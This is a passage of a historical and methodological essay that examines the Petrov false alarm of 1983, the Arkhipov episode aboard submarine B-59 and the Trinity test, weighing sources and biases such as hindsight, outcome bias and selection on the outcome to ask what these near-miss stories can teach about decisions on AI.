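# Petrov, Arkhipov and Trinity: How Near-Miss Stories Are Filtered, and What They Can Show About Decisions on AI

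## The three stories and the questions they raise

Three episodes from the first four decades of the nuclear age often come up in discussions of technology that could end civilisation. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow, dismissed a computer alert of an American missile attack as a false alarm. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Vasily Arkhipov, an officer aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, is supposed to have blocked the firing of a nuclear torpedo. On 16 July 1945 the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded the first one in New Mexico, in the Trinity test. Some of them had earlier wondered whether such an explosion could set the air on fire.

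Many writers class the events of 1962 and 1983 as near misses and draw lessons from them. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from new technology, gave Arkhipov's family an award. *55 Years After Preventing Nuclear Attack, Arkhipov Honored* (Davey, 2017) quotes the institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who expected this century to bring technologies more dangerous than nuclear weapons and thought that humanity would "badly need more people like Arkhipov". Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the stories in a similar way. Whether the stories can support such lessons depends partly on what happened in 1945, 1962 and 1983, and partly on how much anyone can infer from a few cases that became famous because of how they ended.

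### The stories as the public knows them

Most people know these events from retellings, meaning later popular versions in films, articles, award citations or books, rather than from the first-hand record. In the usual retelling of Petrov's night, a siren sounds shortly after midnight and a red panel shows the word "launch". The computer reports one American missile, then four more, and gives the alert its highest reliability rating. With only minutes to decide, Petrov reasons that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, trusts his instincts and tells his superiors that the system has malfunctioned. In this version, the Soviet Union would have fired back if he had reported an attack. The BBC's thirtieth-anniversary article, *Stanislav Petrov*, says his decision "may have saved the world". *The Man Who Saved the World*, written in the year of his death, says he did so "single-handedly".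 Korducki (2025) is more careful, using "helped" in her title, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

In Arkhipov's story, American warships have cornered B-59 near Cuba and are dropping small depth charges to make it surface. The crew have heard nothing from Moscow for days, the temperature on board has passed 45°C, and men are fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, decides that war may already have begun and orders the nuclear torpedo made ready. Firing it requires the consent of three officers. Two agree, but Arkhipov refuses and talks the captain into surfacing. In *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*, Krulwich (2016) granted that the exact details were controversial but still concluded that "it all came down to Arkhipov".

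The Trinity story is about a group. Physicists building the bomb realise that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere has burned. They calculate that the chance is tiny and test the bomb anyway. In the film *Oppenheimer* (2023), a physicist laughingly takes bets on the end of the world, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb, assures an alarmed general that the chances are "near zero", a scene that Smith describes in *Scientists Debunk the Scariest Scene in Oppenheimer*. American University's *What Does 'Oppenheimer' Get Wrong?* (2023) says that the scientists thought the chances low but not zero. Some versions put the chance at slightly less than one in three million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* traces this figure to an interview that the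 physicist Arthur Compton gave the writer Pearl Buck in 1959, and reports that Hans Bethe, who had headed the project's theoretical division, insisted that Buck had misunderstood Compton.

Petrov and Arkhipov are famous for holding back, whereas the scientists at Trinity went ahead, a difference that people who tell all three stories together tend to pass over. Nobody in the Trinity story saves the world, because the danger, if there was one, came from the test itself. Tellers therefore disagree about its moral. LaForge, in *Trinity Bomb Test*, presents it as the ultimate gamble with all life on Earth. One could as easily present it as a model of prudence, since the physicists did the calculations before the test. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, files the whole affair under Manhattan Project lore.

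### Five terms

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The classic experiment is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those students rated the ending they were given as more probable than the others did. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists two failed attempts to repeat the experiment and one success. Someone who already knows that the missiles of 1983 did not exist will find it hard to see the alert as Petrov saw it.

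Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose doctor could offer a bypass operation. The operation would end the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The doctor operates. Students rated that decision higher when they read that the man had lived than when they read that he had died, even though the odds were the same and they agreed that outcomes shouldn't count. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 692 people instead of the original 20.

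The two biases are easy to confuse. Hindsight bias distorts people's sense of how likely an event was, while outcome bias distorts their judgment of the decision even when they have been told the odds. Outcomes still provide some evidence, as Baron and Hershey point out. A person who draws cards from a deck of unknown composition learns something about how many are red, and a person who sees a bad result may reasonably suspect that the decision-maker knew of some danger. But learning from outcomes in the way one learns from card draws requires a series of similar decisions, and a single good or bad outcome does not make a decision wise or foolish.

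Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended a certain way, which hides how often similar cases ended otherwise. *Selecting on the Dependent Variable*, a teaching text, gives the example that people who live to 100 regularly take vitamins. We can't tell from this whether vitamins lengthen life without also looking at people who took vitamins and died at 70. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, wrote that someone who studies only the successes has "only half the information needed". Political scientists had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept labour under control, and had concluded that this control helped growth. When Geddes scored developing countries for labour repression on a four-point scale and included the slow growers, the relationship disappeared. Repression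 accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and growth was slightly slower where repression was greater.

The three nuclear stories can mislead readers in the same way because all of them ended well. Petrov and Arkhipov held back, and the Trinity scientists went ahead. The set includes no one whose restraint brought on a disaster and no one who caused one by going ahead. A reader who knows only Petrov and Arkhipov might therefore conclude that distrusting the instruments is wise, while one who knows only Trinity might conclude that a calculation and a steady nerve are enough.

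A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently, such as "if she had taken an umbrella, she would have stayed dry." Historians make these claims constantly, sometimes implicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Martin Luther King's survival of a 1958 stabbing as an example, which raises the question of what would have happened to the civil rights movement if he had died. "Arkhipov saved the world" is also a counterfactual, though it is worded as a plain statement of fact.

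A branch decision is a human choice at which a scenario of AI development divides into a better and a worse future. For example, if a driver notices soft brakes on the evening before a long journey, an author could write one version of the next day in which he visits a garage and another in which he sets off regardless. A branch decision resembles a counterfactual, but in Petrov's case one branch happened and tellers have to imagine the other, whereas in an AI scenario the author imagines both.

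### When one person is decisive

To claim that one person saved the world is to claim that the person was decisive, meaning that without their act, no other person or safeguard would have produced the same outcome. The claim is true only if three conditions are all met.

- **Imminence.** The harmful act was about to happen. An angry remark or a passing thought is not enough.
- **No backup.** Nobody else and nothing else would have stopped it: no superior officer, second key, technical fault or change of heart.
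- **Consequence.** Catastrophe would have followed from the act, as opposed to something terrible but limited.

People who tell these stories often prove one of the conditions and take the others for granted, but the doubts about each one add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a historian thinks each condition is 80% likely, given the ones before it. Then the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one half. If each is 50% likely, the chance is one in eight.

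Philosophical work on causation explains why the absence of a backup needs its own condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out David Lewis's theory, in which one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. Suppose two marksmen aim at a dictator, and the second lowers his rifle after the first shoots and kills the dictator. The first marksman certainly caused the death, but the death did not depend on him, since the second would otherwise have fired. Similarly, a person may really have stopped a disaster that another safeguard would have stopped anyway. Someone who fails the test may still have acted courageously and deserve every medal.

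Lewis also allowed for chance. On his account, in an uncertain world, an event depends on an earlier one if it would have been much less likely without the earlier one. People telling these stories can therefore make a more modest and often more defensible claim, that a person made catastrophe much less likely.

It also matters which counterfactual a teller has in mind. On Lewis's account, we keep the past fixed up to the moment of the act, change the act, and follow events forward. For Petrov, that means asking what would have happened that night, with the same commanders and radars, if he had reported an attack. Petrov himself preferred to ask what would have happened if someone else had been on shift. He told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to obey, and that another man would have reported the alarm to his superiors. If he was right, his judgement was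 rare, but what those superiors would have done with the alarm is a separate question.

An old example in this literature is the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war," which seems obviously true. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that Lewis's theory made it false, because a world in which Nixon pressed the button and some tiny fault stopped the signal would be much more like our own peaceful world than one in ruins. Lewis replied that the press would leave traces everywhere, so bringing that world back into line with ours would take an enormous miracle to remove them all, not just a tiny fault. The practical lesson for historians is that the absence of war is no reason to suppose that a safeguard would have worked. Anyone who says that something else would have prevented the war has to identify the safeguard and show that it existed.

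### Three ways a retelling can go wrong

Suppose a night watchman smells smoke in a warehouse and puts out a fire, and the local paper reports that he saved the building alone. The paper might have the facts wrong because a second watchman was holding the hose, which we can call a wrong record. It might have the facts right but give him too much credit, because the sprinklers would have come on a minute later. Or it might get both the facts and the credit right but leave out a watchman across town who also smelled smoke, went looking for the fire himself instead of calling the fire brigade, and lost the building. Omitting cases that ended badly does harm only when someone draws a general rule from the story.

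These faults are independent, and each needs a different remedy. Better documents will correct a wrong record, but they will not show how often trusting a gut feeling works. Debunkers can commit all three faults too. The claim that Petrov's superiors would never have launched is a counterfactual, and it needs the same support as the claim that they would have. A sceptic who collects only the false alarms that other people caught has selected on the outcome, as the hero's admirers have.

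Different kinds of evidence help to correct different faults in the stories. Documents made at the time can establish what people ordered, when, and under what rules, but they rarely record what a frightened captain said. Oral history, meaning recollections that interviewers collect from participants, often decades later, can fill that gap, though later events may have coloured those memories. Petrov, for example, did not tell his story for ten years. Psychological experiments can show that people in general are prone to hindsight or to wanting a hero, but they cannot show that a particular witness was. Surveys of near misses give some idea of how common such events are and how often several safeguards stood between an alarm and a launch. Only comparable cases that ended badly can correct for selection on the outcome.

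Probability theory can set limits on what our survival proves, since a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to write about it, but it cannot give the odds of war on a single night. As Fischhoff remarked, nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was nil, 7% or 98.6%, and the only estimate we can rule out is 100%. Finally, exercises and actual decisions about AI can show how people behave when the choice concerns AI and not missiles, though players in an exercise know the consequences aren't real.

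## Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of September 1983

Most of what outsiders know about the night of 26 September 1983 comes from the memories of two men: Petrov and Yuri Votintsev, the general who commanded the Soviet missile and space defences at the time and who first spoke publicly about the incident in 1993. The American journalist David Hoffman interviewed Petrov for the *Washington Post* and later gave the fullest account of the night in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, told an interviewer for Meduza's *Closer now than ever* that he found the evidence "a little bit unreliable". But specialists in orbits and missile forces have been able to check parts of it, and those parts hold up well.

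### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and a software engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on Hoffman's book, he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time refining the software of Oko ("Eye"), the Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. He also worked regular 12-hour shifts at its control centre, Serpukhov-15, to stay familiar with the system. Libak's *Nuclear War* (2004), a Danish newspaper article, adds that he was standing in for a friend that night and had written the instructions for the technical staff. The duty officer was therefore unusually well placed to know how the software could fail.

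Each Oko satellite travelled on an elongated orbit. Near the far end, it viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on, so that the hot exhaust of a rising missile would show up against black space. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, calculated in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) that one satellite could keep watch in this way for about six hours a day, so round-the-clock coverage needed at least four. The designers planned for nine, partly so that several would cover the same fields at once and sunlight would be unlikely to blind them all. Podvig's list of launches and estimated lifetimes leaves only seven satellites in orbit that night, though some accounts give nine. One had failed in August, and another had failed to reach its working orbit in July.

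The alarm came about half an hour after midnight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the geometry. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, some 32,000 km above a dark northern Europe. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field of long-range missiles, lay directly between it and the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, and because the satellite viewed the base edge-on, the light would normally pass through a great deal of air, which absorbs much of it. Near the autumn equinox, however, high clouds above Malmstrom could have acted as mirrors and reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensors, with little air in the way. As sunlight reflected off one cloud after another, the computer reported one launch and then four more.

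Forden and his co-authors call it a guess that sunlight reflected off clouds caused the alarm, but the Soviet response fits that explanation. In 1984 the Soviet Union began to keep a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, which viewed the same missile fields from a different angle, so that a reflection could not cause a false detection from both angles at once. This part of the story depends least on anyone's memory.

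Petrov sat on an upper floor behind glass, looking down on the operations room and its large electronic maps. He told Libak that the duty officer at the next higher command post, about 100 km away, had received the alarm automatically. Petrov rang him on an encrypted line and blurted out that this was insane. The officer answered that he could see it too and told Petrov to do his job. Some minutes later Petrov rang again and reported a false alarm.

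Many retellings leave out these calls. Forden and colleagues wrote that Petrov "took no action", and Radchenko, in the interview in which he questioned the evidence, said that Petrov had decided not to inform his superiors. Readers of these versions will think that he kept the news to himself and hoped it was wrong. In Petrov's own account, his superiors already had the news, and he gave them his judgement of it.

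He gave several reasons for that judgement. His training had taught him to expect a massive American attack, and he didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The operators at the monitors could not see the bright, lengthening trail that a real missile left. Podvig confirms that the satellites carried smaller telescopes whose pictures the operators used as an auxiliary check. Petrov had also noticed that the line between day and night was crossing the United States just as the satellite came into position, which might confuse the satellite's calculations.

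Korducki and Russia Matters add that Soviet ground radars showed no missiles, but this can hardly have helped Petrov decide. According to Lebedev (2004), in *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized*, the satellites could detect missiles about 15 minutes before the radars could. Petrov made up his mind in five minutes or less, when the radar screens would have been empty whether or not missiles were coming. The radars could confirm his judgement afterwards, and people may since have come to treat that confirmation as one of his reasons.

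### What the Soviet Union would have done with a confirmed alarm

Whether Petrov's judgement mattered depends on what the officers and politicians above him would have done if he had judged the alarm to be real. Strategists distinguish three ways of responding to a nuclear attack.

| Posture | When the missiles leave | What a false satellite alarm could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | After sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed | A nuclear strike |
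| Launch under attack | After the first warheads explode, while others are still on their way | Higher readiness, but no strike, since nothing explodes |
| Deep second strike | After the attack is over, using whatever has survived | Higher readiness, but no strike |

Retellings nearly always assume that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning. Uehiro Centre's *Petrov Day*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, calls this the official Soviet strategy. Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, writes that Soviet leaders would have fired back while the American missiles were still in the air. Hunt, in *The Dead Hand*, a historian's review of Hoffman's book, gives Petrov himself ten minutes to decide whether to launch a counterattack, an authority he never had or claimed.

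Podvig rejects the assumption. Once the computer classified the signal as a launch, the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels stood above Petrov: the command centre of the early-warning army, that of the air defence forces and the General Staff. Only the very top could decide to act. Podvig is certain that somebody along the way would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if they had all missed it, he told Korducki, "Nobody would've pressed the button." He said the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which unlocks the system that transmits a launch order but launches nothing. The order itself would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

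This argument rests on the design of the Soviet early-warning system. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, pointed out that the radar network had gaps and the satellites could not detect missiles from submarines, so a commander who meant to rely on warning would have had a system with large gaps. The planners could accept these gaps because they expected war to follow a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days, in which they would disperse and alert their forces. They wanted the system to detect a massive attack, and were not much worried about a small one because they were confident that enough weapons would survive it to retaliate.

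Five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, so even a leader inclined to fire on warning had little reason to hurry. Petrov's best argument, that no one opens a war with five missiles, came from doctrine that he and his superiors had learned in the service.

Other evidence suggests that the Soviet Union would have launched more quickly. Podvig concedes that almost all Western observers in the early 1980s concluded that launch on warning was a main Soviet option, if not the primary one. They had good reason to, because the Soviet Union was putting many of its warheads on land-based missiles that an attacker could destroy in their silos, and such missiles are most useful to a country that means to fire them early. Neither Moscow nor Washington had officially ruled the option out by 2003. Podvig's own view also seems to have shifted. In *The operational status of the Russian space-based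 early warning system*, Podvig (1994) described launch on warning as an important part of both countries' deterrence.

Some of this disagreement is about translation. The Russian summary of that 1994 article uses *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, roughly a "retaliatory strike that meets the attack", where the English uses "launch on warning". Podvig has since translated the same phrase as "launch under attack", and he holds that the Soviet Union was only beginning to prepare for such a strike in the 1980s. It is unclear from the phrase whether the order to launch must wait for the first explosion.

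Testimony from the missile forces suggests that it might not have had to. In the transcript of Flashback Television's documentary *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*, Ivan Yesin, a general who worked on medium-range missiles at the missile forces' headquarters in 1983, recalled exercises in which the top leaders had three or four minutes to decide. He said that officers with a portable launch device stayed close to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and thought Andropov could have sent the order from wherever he was once he learned of an American launch. A country that planned only to ride out an attack would have had little need to drill its leader in deciding so fast. But Yesin said he was speculating about Andropov. He was also discussing a surprise attack during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that November, and he explained that his regiments had moved into the woods so that they could still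 fire if the order came late. Petrov contradicts him on the equipment, having told Libak that the leader did not yet have the famous case of launch codes in 1983.

Maloney (2015), in *Dangerously Straining the System*, quotes another general, Matvei Burlakov, who said in 2005 that the Soviets planned to strike first as soon as tension rose in a crisis. If Burlakov was right, deep second strike is a poor description of Soviet war plans as a whole. His claim matters less for a satellite alarm, because under such a plan the Soviets would strike based on a judgement about the enemy's intentions, before any enemy missiles were launched.

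The American analyst Bruce Blair supplied evidence that can be read either way. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a Soviet system, designed in the 1970s, that would launch thousands of warheads after an attack had killed the leadership. American intelligence watched a test of it in November 1984. Planners who were confident they would fire on warning would have had less need for such a system, which favours Podvig, although a cautious planner might want both. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, gave a minute-by-minute timeline of Russian officials weighing a retaliatory strike after a radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket in January 1995. They labelled the timeline an extrapolation from actual events. It supports the view that Russian leaders would at least have considered firing on warning, though in a different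 decade and under a different government.

On balance, Podvig has the better case for this alarm, because it showed a handful of missiles, came from one type of sensor, and occurred when no crisis had put Soviet forces on alert. His general claim that the Soviet Union would always have waited for explosions is less secure, because he infers it from equipment and procedures, and a frightened leader might have acted differently.

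### General Lata's objections

A harsher Russian critique is PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), written by a graduate of the think tank's internship programme and based partly on letters from Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general. It agrees with Podvig that Petrov had no say in launching missiles and that his duty was to report the alarm to the main early-warning centre. The centre would compare the alarm with other sensors and, if they confirmed it, inform the supreme commander and the defence minister. The paper also makes several claims that need separate checking.

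Lata says that the satellite system was still on trial in 1983 and that the military had not yet connected it to the process for deciding on a launch. If so, the alarm could have had almost no effect. But Podvig, citing Votintsev's 1993 memoirs, reports that the system formally entered service in 1982, once seven satellites were in orbit. Russia Matters reports that Oko went into service before it was fully ready, which may be why Lata remembers it as still on trial. His claim that it was not connected to the launch process is harder to reconcile with the officer who told Petrov over the telephone that he could see the alarm too.

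According to the article, analysing the situation was not Petrov's job, but Forden and colleagues wrote that his centre was supposed to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them. Whether or not Petrov exceeded his instructions, Votintsev, the general in charge of the missile and space defences, told Lebedev that Petrov had acted correctly.

The article's most useful contribution is a comparison of Petrov's interviews, which it finds inconsistent on three matters.

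- **The monitor operators.** In some interviews Petrov said that the rules forbade him to use what the operators saw. In others he said that their failure to see a missile helped him to decide. Both could be true of an officer who let a forbidden source influence him, though he never seems to have put it that way.
- **The red button.** Petrov told a Russian newspaper that there was a button under a sealed metal cap, and that nobody had ever wired it up. Lata says that Serpukhov-15 never had one. In Petrov's account to Libak a red button marked "Start" blinked each time the computer reported a launch, which makes it sound like a warning light. Lebedev turned the same object into a switch that would "start a retaliatory strike". Here the inflation came largely from journalists, since Petrov himself said that the button in front of him did nothing.
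- **His discharge.** Petrov variously mentioned his wife's illness, the logbook and a commission that wanted a scapegoat. The article dismisses all of these and states that the army discharged him for disclosing the events of the night without permission.

The dates are evidence against that last claim. Petrov told Libak that he left the service in the autumn of 1984 to care for his wife, who had a brain tumour. According to Lebedev, he retired several months after the alarm, worn out by stress. South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* also reports that he left soon after the inquiry. The article itself dates the first public mention of the incident to Votintsev's 1993 interview, about nine years after Petrov had left. Petrov could have talked to the wrong colleague in 1984, but the article cites no document or witness for this, not even Lata. It also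 quotes Lata as saying that no decree had ever classified the incident, although he regarded the information as restricted.

The article's tone does not inspire confidence. It accuses the media of "rude, but very efficient propaganda", calls the alarm a routine moment and remarks that the story does not, after all, tarnish the image of the state. "Routine" is an odd description, because by the accounts of Petrov and Votintsev, the general hurried to the bunker that night and the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, ordered an investigation. Lata was also writing more than 36 years after the event, the same weakness the article finds in Petrov.

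### How Petrov's account changed

Petrov's interviews also vary on matters that the PIR Center did not address. In 1999 he told Hoffman that he had had "a funny feeling in my gut". *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a magazine reprint of the article by Forden and his co-authors, added that quotation at the end. In 2004 he gave Libak a more reasoned account, saying that the Americans had no missile defence, so they would have lost at least half of their own population if they had attacked the Soviet Union, and that he did not think them suicidal. In 2015 he told Shuster that he had put the chance of a real attack at 50-50 and had not wanted to be responsible for a third world war. Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, an Associated Press story from the same year, gives the same odds.

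Petrov's reason for reporting a false alarm matters to anyone who wants to learn from him. If he reasoned his way to near certainty that the alarm was false, he is an example of good inference from weak data. If he thought the odds were even and reported a false alarm because he could not bear the alternative, he made a moral choice and happened to be right. He may have had both motives, as people often do, and sixteen years of interviews, many of them in translation, could easily have brought out one and then the other. None of the interviews shows which was stronger in 1983.

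Petrov also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about his colleagues. He told the BBC that another man would have passed the alarm on, but nine years earlier he had told Libak that since nobody else in the country had ever been in his position, it was "difficult to know if others would have acted differently". The earlier answer is better, because a single case cannot show how a different officer would have behaved.

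The core of the story changes little between tellings. The computer reported five launches, Petrov telephoned the alarm in as false, his superiors first praised him, and the investigators then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. Votintsev confirms the report and the initial praise. Petrov said he received no medal because rewarding him would have meant blaming the influential people who had designed the system. This explanation is plausible, but it is also the one most flattering to him.

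### From a general's interview to a feature film

After Votintsev first spoke publicly about the incident, Russian journalists found Petrov and printed a few articles in the mid-1990s, but attention then faded again. The story reached a wide foreign audience through Hoffman's *Washington Post* article in 1999 and the piece by Forden, Podvig and Postol a year later. The magazine reprint ended with an appeal for donations to Petrov, who was living on about $55 a month. An American website took up his cause, and Douglas Mattern, the president of a San Francisco peace group called the Association of World Citizens, searched for him for months to give him an award.

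Libak found Petrov first, in March 2004, but his fame grew after an award ceremony in Moscow on 21 May. Mattern (2004) described the ceremony in *Forgotten Hero Honored* and wrote that Petrov "may have singularly avoided a nuclear war". A Danish film company heard about the award, filmed the ceremony and decided to make a feature film. At the company's request, the association arranged a second award at the United Nations in New York and an interview with the television newsman Walter Cronkite, according to Scoop's *Five Minutes to Save the World*. Hoffman's book came out in 2009, and Petrov received a German prize in 2013. The film, *The Man Who Saved the World*, followed in 2014, with Petrov playing himself.

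The publicity thus came largely from people promoting a cause or a film, who needed Petrov's decision to have been all-important. Petrov died in May 2017, but the obituaries appeared only in September. By then a strong version of the story had become standard even in careful publications. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) said that the officer's quick thinking had "averted nuclear war" and that the Russians "almost certainly" would have struck back after an American attack. The second claim may well be true, but it concerns a real attack, not how Moscow would have responded to a false alarm.

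Petrov did little to encourage talk of his heroism. When Shuster called him about it, he said, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job." In 2004 he said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism and that he had been "in the right place at the right moment" (quoted in Russia Matters). In Libak's kitchen, he stroked a letter from the makers of the website and said it was nice of them to consider him a hero, but that he didn't know whether he was one.

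### Was Petrov decisive?

Of the three conditions for a decisive act (imminence, no backup and consequence), consequence is the easiest to grant. If the Soviet Union had fired on the United States, the Americans would very probably have fired back. Russia Matters cites a Stanford professor's estimate of roughly a hundred million deaths on the first day.

It is much harder to establish that a launch was imminent. No one had prepared a launch order. Several officers and then the political leadership would each have had to accept the alarm, and if Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, they would still have waited for an explosion, which would not have come because the alarm was false.

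There were several backups. The duty officer at the next command post was looking at the same alarm. The General Staff would have found the small number of missiles strange for the same reason Petrov did. If the attack had been real, ground radars should have begun to detect warheads within about 15 minutes. They would have detected none, with perhaps another 15 minutes left before the expected impact.

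These safeguards were imperfect. Podvig himself describes gaps in the radar network, so empty screens would have reassured the generals without ruling out an attack. The other checks were also not fully independent of Petrov. He was an engineer who had worked on the software, so if he had told the next officer that the launches were real, that officer would have found it harder to doubt them.

The more modest claim that Petrov made a catastrophe less likely still stands. Suppose that a confirmed alarm had one chance in ten of getting past every other check, and that the leaders then had one chance in ten of firing before anything exploded. Both figures are invented, and nobody has the evidence to replace them with real ones. On those numbers, Petrov removed a 1% risk of nuclear war. With a hundred million lives at stake on the first day alone, that is equivalent to saving a million people.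 This would be an extraordinary achievement, although "the man who saved the world" would still overstate it.

Podvig has challenged the legend, but he thinks Petrov made a good decision and accepts his account of it. Oko's designers were proud that a computer, not a person, assessed the signals, and Podvig told Korducki that it took "courage and guts" to go against the computer in such a rigid hierarchy. He is confident that no missiles would have been launched. But he grants that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack, and that Petrov did not know either while the siren was sounding.

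## Vasily Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

Petrov gave interviews for about two decades, so readers can at least compare his accounts. Arkhipov made only one known public statement about B-59, the year before he died, and left out his own part. Accounts of his part come from other Soviet submariners and from writers who compiled their memories. They disagree about where the crisis happened, what the captain ordered and what stopped him.

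### The hunt

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay, in northern Russia, for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet Navy wanted a base. Along with ordinary torpedoes, each carried one with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about the warheads. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, reconstructed the voyage from American naval records and two books of veterans' recollections, by the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi and the retired American captain Peter Huchthausen. The submarines had orders to average ten knots, twice the speed at which they could hope to stay hidden. Their cooling systems suited northern seas, so the batteries charged slowly in the warm water south-west of Bermuda. The captains often surfaced at night to run their diesels, which made it easier for aircraft to find them.

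A patrol plane sighted B-59 at dusk on 25 October. Aircraft from the carrier *Randolph* found it again early on 27 October, and helicopters and three destroyers joined the chase. They dropped practice depth charges, explosives about the size of hand grenades, to signal the submarine to surface and identify itself. By then the heat near the engines had reached 60°C, carbon dioxide was approaching a dangerous level, the batteries were almost flat, and Savitsky could not reach Moscow. B-59 surfaced that evening among the American ships. Two days later, with its batteries charged, it dived without warning and escaped.

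It is unclear whether Savitsky knew that the small explosions were signals. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals. Huchthausen reports that Moscow passed it on in its submarine broadcast of 25 October, and Drent accepts that Savitsky had received it. But the commanders have told interviewers that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), an American research institute that publishes declassified documents. If Savitsky had the description, he would have had good reason to take the explosions for signals, at least until some of them seemed much more powerful.

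### Five accounts of one evening

The submarine commanders drafted a report in December 1962, before a debriefing in Moscow the next month. The National Security Archive (2022) thinks Arkhipov probably wrote the text, since he was the main speaker in Moscow. The draft describes American forces as a hundred times stronger than the Soviet ones and claims that an American torpedo missed another of the boats, B-36, only because the boat was diving so fast. It mentions no incident on B-59. The Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep the matter secret. They may well have, since a captain who had ordered his nuclear torpedo made ready had a great deal to lose. But the report would also have left out the incident if it had never happened.

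The story first appeared in print in mid-1995, in a newspaper article by Mozgovoi that drew on interviews with Vadim Orlov, the head of B-59's radio-intercept group. Arkhipov responded two years later at a conference in Moscow. In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), he called the article vile and saw it as part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He said that when B-59 surfaced, aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above its conning tower, shining searchlights and firing more than 300 shells, while destroyers cut across its path.

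According to Arkhipov, the submarine did not use its weapons because the aircraft switched on its searchlights one to three seconds before it opened fire. The light blinded everyone on the bridge, and the commander could not give any orders. When he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat. Arkhipov said that if the commander had been able to see, he might have ordered an emergency dive by instinct, and once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. In this version, Arkhipov played no part in preventing the disaster.

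The National Security Archive reads the speech as implicitly confirming that Savitsky could have used the nuclear torpedo, but Arkhipov said less than that. He used the word "nuclear" only when quoting the article's headline, and the weapons rule he cited applied to conventional arms. He did confirm that Savitsky had a frightening moment on the surface and might have taken the Americans for attackers. He neither confirmed nor denied that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo. Still, he had an audience and good reason to deny Orlov's central claim if he knew it was false, and his failure to do so is modest evidence in Orlov's favour.

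Orlov's fuller account appeared in Mozgovoi's 2002 book, and the Archive has published an English translation as *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Orlov was 25 in 1962 and on his first long submarine voyage. During the chase he worked beside the navigator, plotting the American ships' movements. In his account, the crisis happened under water. After about four hours of explosions, which felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer, something stronger went off and the crew thought the end had come. Savitsky summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. He shouted that the war might already have started and added, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Then he got his anger under control and, after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, decided to surface.

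In Orlov's account, Savitsky orders the torpedo prepared but never orders it fired, and nobody votes or refuses. Savitsky consults Arkhipov and one other man, but Orlov doesn't say what either advised. In *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, their introduction to the collection that includes the translation, Burr and Blanton (2002) wrote that Arkhipov calmed Savitsky down. They may have been relying on what Orlov had said that month at a conference in Havana, but the account they published doesn't mention Arkhipov calming him.

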